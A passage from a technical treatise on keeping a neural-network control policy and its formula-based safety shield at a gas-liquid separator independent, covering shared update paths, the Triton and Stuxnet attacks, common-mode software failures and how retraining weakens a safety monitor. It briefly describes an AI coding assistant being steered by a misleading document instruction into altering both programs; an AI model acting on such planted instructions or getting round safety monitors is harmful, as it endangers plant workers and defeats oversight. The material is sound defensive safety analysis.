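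Suppose technicians connect a laptop to the separator's shield for four hours a month, less than 1 per cent of the time. Whatever the laptop writes stays in force after they disconnect it. If the technicians load the shield's program twelve times a year, and one load in 500 leaves a wrong limit that nobody notices until the yearly test, the shield gets 0.024 wrong limits a year. Each lasts six months on average, so the shield has a wrong limit 1.2 per cent of the time. If the shield fails whenever the limit is wrong, these errors alone more than double the 0.01 probability of failure on demand used in the first example.

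If the laptop that programs the shield also programs the policy's computer, one bad session can change the controller and disable the shield, which adds to *c*, the rate of causes that defeat both. If the laptop programs the safety system too, that session can also change the fixed 30 cm trip.

### One change, from drain test to final check

Suppose a drain test reveals the error in the valve model from the earlier examples: the separator's outlet valve passes 0.05 cubic metres a second when fully open, not 0.04. The shield's condition becomes

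level ≥ 30 + 2.5*v* + 12.5*v*²

which requires 45 cm with the valve fully open, up from 42. The owner also asks the policy's supplier to retrain it on a corrected simulator. The next table follows both changes through a careless but plausible process.

| Step | What happens | What the policy and the shield share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the model | A process engineer enters the new capacity in the simulator and the shield's formula | The engineer and the test result |
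| Retrain | The supplier trains the policy on its own servers and sends back a file | The supplier's remote connection, if the supplier also maintains the shield |
| Store | The engineer puts both files in the plant's code repository | The repository and every account that can write to it |
| Approve | A supervisor accepts both changes in one request | The supervisor and the log-in directory |
| Sign | A server adds a digital signature to each file | The signing key and the server that holds it |
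| Download | A technician loads both files | The technician, the laptop and the programming software |
| Check | The technician reads both programs back and compares them with the stored files | The same laptop and repository again |

Suppose the engineer types 1.25 instead of 12.5. With the valve fully open, the shield does not act until the level falls to 33.75 cm, and by the time the valve has shut, the level is below 19 cm. The signature is valid, and the final comparison shows no difference because the stored file contains the same error. The supervisor could have caught the error by working out one value by hand. A technician could catch it by stopping the inflow and noting the level at which the shield acts.

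An adversary who controls the laptop can also defeat the final comparison. The technician reads the result on the same laptop that loaded the program, so it can load an altered program and then display a false "no difference". The check adds independence only if somebody runs it from another computer.

The two changes can be installed separately. The new shield limit is stricter, so it is safe with the old policy as well as the new one. The owner can load the limit first, test it, and install the retrained policy a week later from a different laptop. If a change relaxes the limit and the new policy is more cautious than the old one, the policy should be installed first.

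### Triton

In 2017 attackers put malware on safety controllers at a petrochemical plant, which E&E News identified as Petro Rabigh in Saudi Arabia. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how the attackers moved from the office network through the plant network to the safety system, and attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute.

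In the Triton attack, the attackers reached the safety controllers through the workstation used to program them. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* (2017) reports that the security company FireEye found that the attackers had gained remote access to this workstation. Another security company, Dragos, found that the safety system was connected to the plant's operations network, against recommended practice. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) covers a talk by Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the attack. He said that the plant had a secure architecture "on paper", but that the boundary between the office and plant networks was badly configured.

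The one remaining physical barrier was a key switch on Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers, which has one position for running and another for programming. According to ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), a US government advisory on industrial security, the malware could install itself only with the key in "PROGRAM". Staff had left it there while the plant was running. They had also left the controller cabinets unlocked, according to Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident*, a report from a lunch for media and analysts.

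On the evening of 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems stopped part of the complex. Engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant, according to E&E News. Each controller has redundant processors that compare their programs. FireEye found that this comparison had failed, and the FBI attributes the failure to bugs in the malware. The safety system responded as designed, as Schneider has stressed, but it was responding to an error by the attackers. The comparison would probably not have detected a harmful program that was identical on every processor. Andy Kling of Schneider said that without the shutdown the malware could have stayed in place for years.

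The plant had already had a warning one Saturday in June, when a Triconex controller shut down. Nobody recognised an attack, so the attackers had two more months. Gutmanis blames Schneider, which he says took logs from the controller and looked for a mechanical fault but did not investigate the rest of the plant. Schneider, however, told Dark Reading that it was not on site and that the customer removed the processors and sent them to a laboratory in California. Removing their power had erased their memory, so the laboratory could only establish that the hardware worked. On Schneider's account, a normal response to a broken controller destroyed the evidence of a compromise.

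Other points also remain open or disputed.

- **How many controllers.** Early reports mentioned one. Gutmanis counted six, some of them protecting burners, and said that the worst outcome could have been a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide.
- **Which key.** Control Global's *Anatomy of a cyber-attack and successful recovery* (2018) has the workstation in program mode. ICS-CERT and Dragos both place the switch on the controller, which is more credible because the switch is a physical part of it.
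- **A flaw in the product.** In December 2017 Kling said the malware used no inherent vulnerability. ICS-CERT later listed two, which Schneider and the government had found during the investigation.
- **The purpose.** The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that the attackers designed the malware to stop the safety systems from working while they appeared normal. No court has tested this allegation. Gary Williams of Schneider said in 2018 that the company still did not know the intent.

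The last point matters most for common causes, because disabling a safety system does no physical damage until something creates a demand on it. ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (another name for Triton) says that somebody had very likely developed a companion program for the control system, though ICS-CERT had not seen one. Larry O'Brien of the consultancy ARC said the attackers had also breached the plant's control system, which came from a different supplier. If he is right, they had access to both the means of creating a demand and the protection against it.

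Miller, Brubaker and colleagues (2019) confirmed in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* that FireEye was dealing with an intrusion by the TRITON attackers at a second facility.

### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet malware, aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, contained code to attack both the control and protection systems of the centrifuges. Langner, who analysed the code, describes separate attacks on separate controllers, with no coordination between them, though many accounts treat them as one attack.

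Natanz ran thousands of fragile centrifuges, connected in groups called cascades. A protection system isolated any centrifuge that began to vibrate and opened a relief valve if the gas pressure in a cascade rose too high. The earlier attack targeted this system. It trapped gas in the centrifuges and kept the relief valves shut, so the pressure rose. The protection program kept running, but it received a looped 21-second recording of normal readings, and its commands no longer reached the valves. The same recording fed the operators' screens and the software alarms.

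Each relief valve had its own small pressure controller, but this was not an independent layer because it took its settings from the main controller. Langner assumes, with some uncertainty, that the attackers changed the small controllers' calibration so that any pressure looked normal. Pressure measurement was not separated from the ability to change how the readings were interpreted.

The later attack, in 2009, changed the centrifuges' speed but left the protection working. It raised the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions a minute for fifteen minutes, and about a month later slowed the machines almost to a stop before speeding them up again. The attack suspended the normal control program, so any screen that took its values from the controller would have kept showing the last ones. Many publications wrongly say that this attack replayed recorded readings. The protection could still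 isolate a broken centrifuge, which limited the damage to the cascade but did not save the rotor.

Both attacks depended on computers that engineers used to program the controllers, though the later version could also spread through other machines. Siemens made both kinds of controller. Nobody outside has established how many controllers the malware infected, so the amount of damage is unknown.

A similar replay would defeat the separator's shield even if the shield had its own computer and transmitter. An adversary who can reprogram the shield can feed it half a minute of steady level readings while the vessel drains. A float switch wired to the shutdown valve would still act, because its height is fixed by where it is bolted to the vessel and cannot be changed from a workstation.

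### How many safety systems are exposed

There appears to be no public survey of how often people can reach a safety system from a workstation that also serves the control system. Processing Magazine's *Silent failure* asserts that most safety systems in service are no longer isolated and that remote access by suppliers is routine. That may well be true, but the article does not present these claims as measured findings.

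The nearest figures come from a survey by the training organisation SANS. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports that regulated sites had about as many incidents as others but roughly half the financial losses and safety impacts. A summary of the survey by the security company Insane Cyber adds that half of the reported incidents began with unauthorised access from outside, and that few organisations had advanced controls on remote access. These figures don't show how many of the workstations involved could have changed a safety limit.

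The integrated platforms that suppliers promote, as in Rockwell Automation's *How Integrated SIS Can Boost Efficiency*, probably make shared workstations more common. An owner can count the shared workstations at a plant by listing every computer that holds the safety programming software or the project files, then checking which networks each has been on in the past year.

### What the recommendations remove and leave

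After Triton, Schneider advised owners to isolate the safety network, connect its workstations to nothing else, scan every USB drive and check laptops for malware. ICS-CERT reproduced this advice. Jamal and Daniels list the same measures in their 2020 article and consider all of them straightforward except isolation, because the word has no agreed meaning. They also want owners to draw up threat models for their own plants and to settle the architecture when they buy the equipment, because the architecture will probably stay unchanged for many years. The FBI also recommends regular audits of the physical keys and a one-way gateway for data leaving the safety system.

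The next table also includes measures from ordinary engineering practice. Two-person approval, for example, is on neither Schneider's published list nor the FBI's.

| Measure | What it removes | What it leaves | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated workstation | Malware and mistakes from the policy's tools and from office use | Infected files that someone carries to it | People who never connect it elsewhere |
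| Separate accounts | One stolen password that opens both systems | Malware that acts while the right person is logged in | The software that checks log-ins |
| Physical key switch | Changes outside an authorised session | Changes during a session, and anything already loaded | The switch, provided someone turns it back |
| Two-person approval | One person's mistake or malice | A false file or screen that both people trust | People, or software that refuses a single approval |
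| Signed files | Alterations after signing | Errors made before signing, and misuse of the signing key | The controller, if it rejects unsigned files |
| Comparison with an offline copy | Unexplained changes, even by unknown malware | Errors in the copy, or a controller that returns a false program | People who make the comparison |
| Tools from different suppliers | One software flaw or bad update that affects both | One laptop that holds both tools | The choice of equipment |

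The last column separates procedures, which work as long as someone follows them, from mechanisms, which block a change whatever people do. The key switch combines the two. With the key in "RUN", the controllers at Petro Rabigh would have blocked the installation, but returning the key to "RUN" was a procedure, and it wasn't followed. Eric Cosman of ARC called leaving the key in the program position "inexcusable". That criticism is fair, but the protection still depends on someone turning the key.

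Schneider and the FBI both recommend an alarm on the operators' screens whenever the key is in "PROGRAM", but operators soon stop noticing an alarm that stays on for weeks. For the separator, a better arrangement would be a relay that switches the valve to the conventional controller while the shield's key is in "PROGRAM". If someone forgets to turn the key back, the plant loses the benefits of the policy, so somebody will look for the reason.

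Even a well-managed key only restricts when changes can happen. If technicians need it for 48 hours a year, changes are possible for about 1/180 of the year. This protects very well against a misdirected download, but an adversary who controls the workstation can wait for the next session, and turning the key back afterwards doesn't remove what was installed. The key therefore protects best if sessions are rare and the workstation is uncompromised.

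A dedicated workstation is less likely to pick up malware, especially the random kind that an engineer might get from e-mail. It also avoids a difficulty that The 61508 Association notes with shared workstations, which have to belong to both the control zone and the safety zone. But engineers still have to transfer new project files onto it, and it is prone to the neglect that Jamal and Daniels describe in isolated systems, so a laptop kept in a locked drawer for most of the year may well be the least updated computer on site.

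Signing updates provides less protection if the signing key is on the engineering workstation. ICS-CERT's *HatMan* notes that later Triconex models accept signed programs, but that the certificates are on the programming workstation, so an adversary with access to it could sign malicious updates. ICS-CERT calls the measure a stopgap at best. Signing provides much more protection if the owner keeps the key on a separate offline computer, where a second engineer recalculates a few limits before signing. Two-person approval then covers the actual file and not just a description of it.

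Williams told Control Global that when Schneider suspects an intrusion, it compares the workstation's software with an untouched version to find code that should not be there. This method works even on malware nobody has seen before. An owner can check the shield's program the same way, using a computer that was not used for the download. Because a compromised controller might return a false copy, the owner should also drain some liquid and check that the shield acts at the calculated level.

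Buying the two systems from different suppliers protects against one supplier's bad update. It seems to have offered little protection at Petro Rabigh, if O'Brien is right that the attackers had got into both systems. It offers even less if the technician installs both programming tools on one laptop for convenience.

None of these measures covers the instruments. Many plants have a separate computer that sets the ranges and calibration of their transmitters, and Jamal and Daniels note that fully integrated plants may use one such system for both control and safety instruments. In the separator, a shared system could make two independent level transmitters read 20 cm too high within minutes. LOGIIC, an oil-industry programme that tests security products, found that encrypting the traffic between computers protects against attacks on the network but not against malware on the instrument-management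 computer itself. Some transmitters have an internal switch that blocks changes to their settings. The switch is free to use, but someone has to go to the vessel at each calibration.

The strongest mechanisms are those that a workstation can't change. For example, a mechanical stop could limit the outlet valve to 70 per cent of its travel, whatever the policy and the shield's program contain, and a technician would need a spanner to remove it. At the normal inflow of 0.02 cubic metres a second, the level would then take 80 seconds to fall from 60 to 30 cm, instead of 40 seconds with the valve fully open. However, the stop doesn't prevent gas blow-by, and it restricts the policy when a large slug of liquid arrives.

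### Retraining and remote delivery

Technicians use the update path more often when the controller is learned. Suppose the owner retrains the separator's policy every month but changes the shield only once a year. If each update reloads both, the shield is loaded twelve times a year, as in the calculation at the start of this section. If the shield stays locked while technicians update the policy, it is loaded once a year, and at the same error rate the time it spends with a wrong limit falls from 1.2 to 0.1 per cent.

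Approval also gives less assurance for a learned policy than for the shield's formula. A supervisor comparing two versions of the formula can see that 12.5 has become 1.25. Retraining may change nearly all of a network's weights, the numbers that define it, and no reviewer can tell from them whether the policy will open the valve at the wrong moment. Approval has to rest on tests, which cover only some conditions. Monthly retraining leaves no time for a trial as long as Yokkaichi's six months, so the owner has to assume that a bad policy will sometimes be approved and has to keep the shield off the policy's update path.

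Suppliers may want to deliver new policies over a remote connection, which is dangerous if the supplier's own network has been compromised. A U.S. Department of Justice indictment alleges that, between 2012 and 2014, Russian intelligence officers broke into the networks of companies that made control-system equipment and software, and hid malware in their legitimate updates. They allegedly infected more than 17,000 devices by this and other methods. Checking the sender would not have helped the customers who downloaded these updates, because they came from the right supplier.

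For the separator, the supplier's connection can end at a separate test computer, where the owner runs the new policy on a simulator before anyone takes it into the plant. Some common file formats for neural networks can carry program code along with the weights. The owner should ask for a format that contains only numbers and let software already on the policy's computer interpret them. A malicious supplier or intruder can then still deliver a harmful policy, which the shield is designed to handle, but not a program for breaking into the shield. This advantage is lost if the same supplier updates the shield over the same connection.

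### Coding assistants on both sides

An AI coding assistant can also introduce the same error into both the policy and the shield. Suppose one assistant writes the input code for both and assumes that the level transmitter measures from the outlet, when it actually measures from the vessel floor, 20 cm lower. The policy then holds the true level at 40 cm above the outlet instead of the intended 60 cm. With the valve fully open, the shield acts at a reading of 45 cm, when the true level is 25 cm, and the level falls to 10 cm before the valve has closed. If the assistant also wrote the tests, they probably contain the same assumption and pass.

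A human engineer working on both control and safety could also make this mistake in both, which is why The 61508 Association prefers separate teams. But two teams that use the same assistant may be less independent than they appear. If each team has its own assistant, they no longer share a session, but both assistants may still make the same error. For a formula as short as the separator's, it is safest for an engineer to write the shield's logic by hand and derive the test values from the vessel's drawings and a drain test.

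Access to the two programs matters as much as who wrote them. An assistant that can write to both repositories is in effect a shared account, and a misleading instruction in a document it reads could lead it to alter both programs. Telling the assistant to leave the shield alone is a procedure, which works only if the assistant follows it. Denying it write access to the shield's files is a mechanism that enforces the restriction, as is keeping the shield controller's key switch in "RUN".

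## Whether different designs fail independently

Suppose the separator's shield now has its own level transmitter, computer, power supply, wiring and laptop, and nobody who works on the policy has access to it. The policy is a neural network, and the shield is a one-line formula written by a different engineer. Both can still fail at the same time because both were designed from the same knowledge of the plant.

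Vessel pressure is an example. The flow through the outlet valve grows with the square root of the pressure difference across it, so a difference 44 per cent above normal increases the flow by 20 per cent. If the hazard study assumed normal pressure, the shield acts at 42 cm with the valve fully open. On a high-pressure day the level then drops by 14.4 cm before the valve has shut, ending at 27.6 cm, below the safety system's trip point. As with the wrong valve capacity earlier, the policy's simulator contains the same error.

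| Shared source | What both designs can inherit | More independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Nobody listed high pressure as a threat to the level | A second study by people who have not read the first |
| Plant model | The simulator and the formula use one wrong valve capacity | A drain test |
| Specification | Both aim at a limit that is itself too low | A limit recalculated from the vessel's drawings |
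| Operating data | The logs that trained the policy and set the shield's margins contain no well start-up | Records from other years or a similar plant |
| Hard operating conditions | Surging flow is difficult to control and difficult to predict | None, though the shield can act earlier in such conditions |

Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) point out in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, a review for aircraft designers, that writing more programs does not correct a wrong requirement. A second specification helps only if someone else writes it. In an experiment at UCLA, programmers worked from three specifications in three languages, but one person had written all three.

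### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers have long hoped that people who work separately will make different mistakes. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version of the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. With only two versions, a disagreement can trigger a safe action. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if their results differed.

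The benefit depends on how often the versions fail together. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of this. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and each had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further inputs and compared their answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

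Six of the programs never failed, and on average a program failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 inputs. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, which is too large to be explained by chance.

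Some of the shared faults were simple gaps in reasoning. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. This fault made one program fail on 231 inputs and another fail on 37 of the same inputs. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems also made several of the same mistakes as others.

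The tenfold excess is an average, and the excess varies widely between pairs. Programs 3 and 20, from different universities, failed together 325 times, when about two joint failures would be expected if they failed independently. Programs 6 and 22 failed together 15 times, against an expected 11. The owner of a particular pair therefore learns little about it from the average.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application. But the experiment favored the method in one respect, because they had rewritten the specification after an earlier project exposed its ambiguities. They attributed none of the common faults to the specification. In most plants, specification errors would add to the common faults.

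### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the programs Knight and Leveson studied came from a casual classroom process with too little testing. The UCLA group later ran an experiment with six programs and found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. They took this as evidence that a stricter process gives different results.

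In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because voting fails when programs fail on the same input, and quite different faults can cause that. The UCLA group had published no failure rates for those six programs and had not tested whether failures were independent. Testing after acceptance found only five more faults, again including an identical pair.

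The reply gives one side's account, but it cites a confirmation that is difficult to dismiss. A group led by David Eckhardt of NASA ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. John Kelly, one of the four critics, belonged to that group. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded from a formal model that small changes in the development environment would do little to reduce the faults behind correlated failures.

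A second version is still useful. According to the reply, groups of three programs with a majority vote failed on about 0.004 per cent of inputs, roughly 18 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600 times, so assuming independence greatly overstates the benefit.

Ashmore and colleagues cite a 2006 study of more than 36,000 programs submitted to a programming website, which found that adding a second version helps less as the individual programs become more reliable. Knight and Leveson had earlier suggested a possible reason, which is that compilers and tests may catch unusual mistakes first, while common mistakes survive because the people who write the tests make them too.

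The question has become practical again because language models can write extra versions cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions of one specification. The lower cost removes a major objection to the method, but it does not make the failures more independent.

### Why separate work does not give separate failures

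In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee explained mathematically why separately developed programs fail together more often than independence would predict. In their model, programmers work entirely separately, but some inputs are harder than others for everyone. This shared difficulty alone makes joint failures more frequent than the product of the individual failure rates.

Suppose that 10 per cent of the separator's demands arise while operators are starting a well, when flow and pressure surge. Two separately written shields each miss 10 per cent of these hard demands and none of the others. Each shield therefore misses 1 per cent of all demands, and multiplying the two figures gives a joint failure in 0.01 per cent. The real figure is

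0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1 per cent, ten times higher. Within each kind of demand the two shields do fail independently. But a miss by one shield shows that the demand was a hard one, and on a hard demand the other shield's chance of missing is 10 per cent, not 1 per cent.

In general, if difficulty means the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input, then

average joint failure = (average failure)² + variance of the difficulty.

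A variance is never negative, so separately written programs fail together, on average, at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if all inputs are equally hard. In the example, the variance is 0.0009, nine times the 0.0001 probability of joint failure that independence alone would give.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs written by deliberately different methods. Inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for another, so the extended model replaces the variance with a covariance, which measures whether the same inputs tend to be hard for both. If the covariance is negative, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the next table, each design's overall failure rate stays at 1 per cent and only the overlap between their hard inputs changes.

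| Demands that are hard for both designs | Joint failures per demand | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the same ones) | 0.001 | 10 times worse |
| 5% | 0.0005 | 5 times worse |
| 1% (overlap by chance) | 0.0001 | Equal |
| None | 0 | Better |

The best theoretical argument for pairing a neural network with a formula is that the two may fail in different situations. The policy may do badly on a pattern of slugs that was rare in training, but the pattern doesn't affect the formula, which always assumes that the inflow has stopped. The formula fails at high pressure, which a policy trained on real plant data might handle well. Instruments that work on different principles help for the same reason.

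Whether the policy and the formula have different hard demands depends on the plant. If starting a well brings both unusual slugs and high pressure, they will both perform worst at the same time, no matter how little code they share. An engineer can list the conditions that are hard for each and look for overlap, but this will miss conditions that nobody has thought of.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems*, see no feasible way to validate that components fail independently in systems that have to interpret their surroundings, because some situations are hard for every component and do not seem to become rarer as engineers study more of them. They think engineers can still establish modest confidence in independence and detect signs that it is missing. They also criticise safety functions for self-driving cars that rely on the learned controller's own picture of the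 road, and so share its state estimate.

### How further training can weaken a monitor

Unlike a second version of a program, a shield does not face a fixed set of inputs, because the policy determines many of the situations in which the shield has to act. Its probability of failure on demand therefore depends on both the policy and the shield, so retraining the policy can change that probability even if the shield stays the same.

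*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) measured this effect with a simulated car. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning drove the car. A separate monitor with no learned parts used lidar, which the network did not use, and braked if it detected an imminent collision. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version on the same 2,400 trips, with four levels of traffic.

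Each trip had two runs. In the first, the monitor was off, and the trip ended when the car crashed or arrived. The second repeated the recorded actions, but the monitor could brake only in the last two seconds before the crash, so it could prevent crashes but not cause any. The results below are for the lightest traffic.

| Training stage | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share the monitor prevented | Prevented per km | Not prevented per km |
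|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.17 | 0.125 |

Between stages 2 and 5, training removed more than half of the crashes that the monitor would have prevented and none of those it would have missed. The network therefore became much safer without the monitor but no safer with it. Averaged over the four levels of traffic, the car with the monitor crashed 0.154 times per kilometre at stage 2 and 0.174 times at stage 5. Combining the new network's crash rate with the monitor's earlier success rate would have given a prediction of 0.107.

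The monitor still helped at every stage, and the car was safer at stage 5 than at stage 1. The researchers do not claim that the numbers carry over to real vehicles. Their car crashed every few kilometres even at its best, and it did not improve steadily, since stage 3 was worse than stage 2. The experiment shows that the effect can happen but does not measure how often. That is enough to rule out the common safety argument that an owner can test the monitor once and then improve the controller freely.

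The same can happen in the separator. Suppose the policy creates one demand a year and the shield misses one in a hundred, so that *f* × *p* is 0.01 a year. Retraining then removes nine tenths of the demands that the shield handles and none of those it misses. Demands fall to 0.109 a year, but the shield now misses 9 per cent of them, so *f* × *p* is still 0.01 a year. An assessor who keeps the old value of *p* would calculate about 0.001 a year and wrongly conclude that the new policy is a ninefold improvement.

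### Training with the shield active

An owner might hope to avoid the loss of effectiveness by training the policy together with its shield. Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether using the monitor's alerts in training would make that loss worse. The answer probably depends on how much an intervention lowers the policy's reward during training.

If interventions carry no penalty, training does not discourage the policy from operating near the limit. The policy can run the separator at 43 cm with the valve fully open and rely on the shield to intervene each time, which increases *f*. If every intervention is penalised, the policy learns to avoid whatever the shield detects, so a growing share of the remaining demands are ones the shield misses, which increases *p*. A penalty for accidents would discourage those too, but only if the accidents occur in the simulator. If the simulator makes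 the same wrong pressure assumption as the shield, they do not occur there, and the policy never receives the penalty.

Ignoring the shield during training can also cause problems. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a self-driving car's main controller has to take its emergency brake into account, because a safe manoeuvre may still trigger the brake. They want designers to develop the layers together while preserving the differences the safety argument relies on, but concede that this is challenging. For the separator, a reasonable compromise is to train with the shield active and then test the finished policy on a simulator built from a different model, first without the shield and then with it.

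### The beta factor and its checklist

For redundant hardware, engineers usually avoid a detailed model of difficulty and use the beta factor, the assumed share of common-cause failures. Suppose two channels each fail on 1 per cent of demands, and either one alone could prevent the accident. If they fail independently, both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of demands. With a beta factor of 10 per cent, the figure is

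0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011.

The shared failures account for more than nine tenths of that. Making both channels ten times as reliable would improve the result a hundredfold if they failed independently, but only about elevenfold with the same beta factor.

Part 6 of IEC 61508 includes a checklist for choosing the beta factor. In the draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), engineers score points for each precaution, and a higher total gives a lower factor. They score sensors, logic and actuators separately. The points fall into two columns, *X* for precautions that work better if the equipment tests itself and *Y* for the others. The total is *X* + *Y* for failures that self-tests cannot find and *X*(*Z* + 1) + *Y* for those they can. *Z* ranges from 0 to 2 and increases with how much the tests cover and how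 often they run.

For example, the separator has two level sensors that work on different physical principles (7.5 points in *X*). Different people maintain them at different times (2.5 in *X*), and their cables are routed separately (1 in *X*, 2 in *Y*). The total is 13. If self-tests find at least 90 per cent of failures and run more than once every two hours, *Z* is 1.5 and the total for detectable failures rises to 29.5. The owner may use this higher total only if a detected fault leads to a shutdown or a repair before the remaining channel can fail.

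The checklist's weights reflect its focus on hardware failures. In the table for logic, environmental testing against heat, vibration and interference earns 20 points, while using separate designers who do not communicate earns 2. IEC restricts the method to hardware and considers it impractical to model software failures this way. It also explains that the tables rest on engineering judgement because no data existed to calibrate them.

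### What the field data show

The Norwegian research institute SINTEF later collected such data from oil and gas plants. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations with staff who knew the equipment. They identified dangerous failures that had gone undetected until a test or a demand, and worked out how many had a common cause. The values they recommended were about two to four times those in the 2013 edition of SINTEF's own handbook.

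| Equipment | Beta factor, 2013 handbook | Beta factor, field review | Joint failure of two channels that each fail on 1% of demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown and blowdown valves | 5% | 12% | 0.0013 |
| Pressure safety valves | 5% | 11% | 0.0012 |
| Fire dampers | 5% | 20% | 0.0021 |
| Fire and gas detectors | 7% | 15% | 0.0016 |
| Process transmitters | 6% | 15% | 0.0016 |

The earlier calculations for shared sensors assumed 5 per cent. At 15 per cent, accidents in which all the separator's level transmitters freeze together rise from 0.002 to 0.006 a year.

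The estimates behind these averages vary widely. For shutdown valves, they ranged from 5 per cent at one installation to 40 per cent at another. If two valves each fail on 1 per cent of demands, the probability that both fail on the same demand is 0.0006 with the lower estimate and 0.004 with the higher. Some installations had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups. Hauge and colleagues therefore supply checklists for adjusting the averages to a particular plant.

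The beta factor also depends on the formula used to calculate it. Among level transmitters, 13 of 54 dangerous failures belonged to three common-cause events, one of which disabled nine transmitters. This gives a beta factor of 13, 18 or 24 per cent. The researchers settled on 15 per cent for all process transmitters, partly because they had few failures of some types. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) has since updated the handbook's values with much more data.

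Many of the recorded causes were design mistakes rather than wear. In one event, 11 valves failed to close because someone had installed a type that opens on loss of power or signal where the plant needed one that closes. In another, poorly designed hydraulic connections made 19 valves close too slowly. Two identical shutdown valves on the separator would share either mistake, even with separate cables and power supplies.

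### Why the method gives no figure for a new pair or an attack

SINTEF could estimate a beta factor because oil companies run thousands of similar valves and record how they fail. A newly trained policy and its shield have no such history. They are also different components, so observing one's failures reveals little about what share of them will also affect the other. Any value the owner picked would be based on other equipment, and retraining could make even a correct value out of date within a month.

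An average over demands is again the wrong figure for a compromise. In the two-kinds example, an adversary who waits for a well start-up raises the chance of a joint failure from 0.1 to 1 per cent. An adversary who knows a combination of pressure and inflow that defeats both designs, and can bring it about, will succeed every time. The checklist gives some credit for locked cabinets, but its output is still a share of random hardware failures and does not measure whether one stolen password opens both systems.

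### Testing the pair together

The owner can measure joint failures directly by adapting the method of Terrosi and colleagues. The test for the separator would have five steps.

1. Build a simulator from drain tests and plant records that neither the policy's trainers nor the shield's designer used.
2. Draw starting levels, inflows, pressures and faults from realistic operation, with extra runs for conditions known to be hard.
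3. Run the policy without the shield and record each run in which the level falls below 30 cm.
4. Repeat those runs with the actual shield controller connected, and count how many it prevents. Then run the whole set again with the shield free to act at any time, to find accidents it causes.
5. Repeat all of this whenever the policy, the shield or the plant changes.

The result should include both the share of accidents the shield prevents and the number that remain with it active. After retraining, the share may fall because the policy no longer causes the accidents that were easy to prevent. This is harmless if the number of remaining accidents also falls.

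Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the shield misses fewer than one demand in a thousand takes about 3,000 demands without a miss. For one in a million, it takes about 3 million. A simulator can run that many, but the results are only as good as the simulator, and a wrong pressure assumption would affect all 3 million runs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that versions fail independently at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs. Long service does not rule out simultaneous failures either. Ashmore and colleagues describe an Airbus A330 whose three primary flight-control computers failed almost simultaneously as it landed in Taipei in 2020. The software had completed more than 8.7 million flights without showing this problem.

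Extra runs in hard conditions make better use of a limited number of tests. If start-ups cause 10 per cent of demands, 3,000 start-up demands without a miss put an upper limit of about one in 10,000 on the share of all demands missed during start-up. Random sampling would need 30,000 demands to include as many start-ups.

To test against a compromise, the owner should have engineers or a search program look for any combination of conditions and policy commands that the shield fails to stop, rather than use a random sample. This search produces individual cases, not a failure rate. Finding none does not prove the pair safe, but the owner can remove each case found before an adversary uses it.

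## Whether a separate safety system beneath the shield is enough

Koelemij would claim no risk reduction for the shield and rely on the safety system beneath it. The owner then no longer has to prove that the policy and the shield fail independently. But the safety system must be reliable enough for the demands the policy places on it, and it must not fail together with the policy. Process plants usually check that reliability with a calculation that assumes the safety system and the policy won't fail together.

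### Multiplying the layers

Layer-of-protection analysis, the method Boudreaux criticised for shared devices, takes one initiating event at a time and multiplies its yearly frequency by each layer's probability of failure on demand. The result must not exceed the frequency the company tolerates. Engineers often do the same calculation with risk reduction factors, where layers with factors of 10 and 100 have a combined factor of 1,000.

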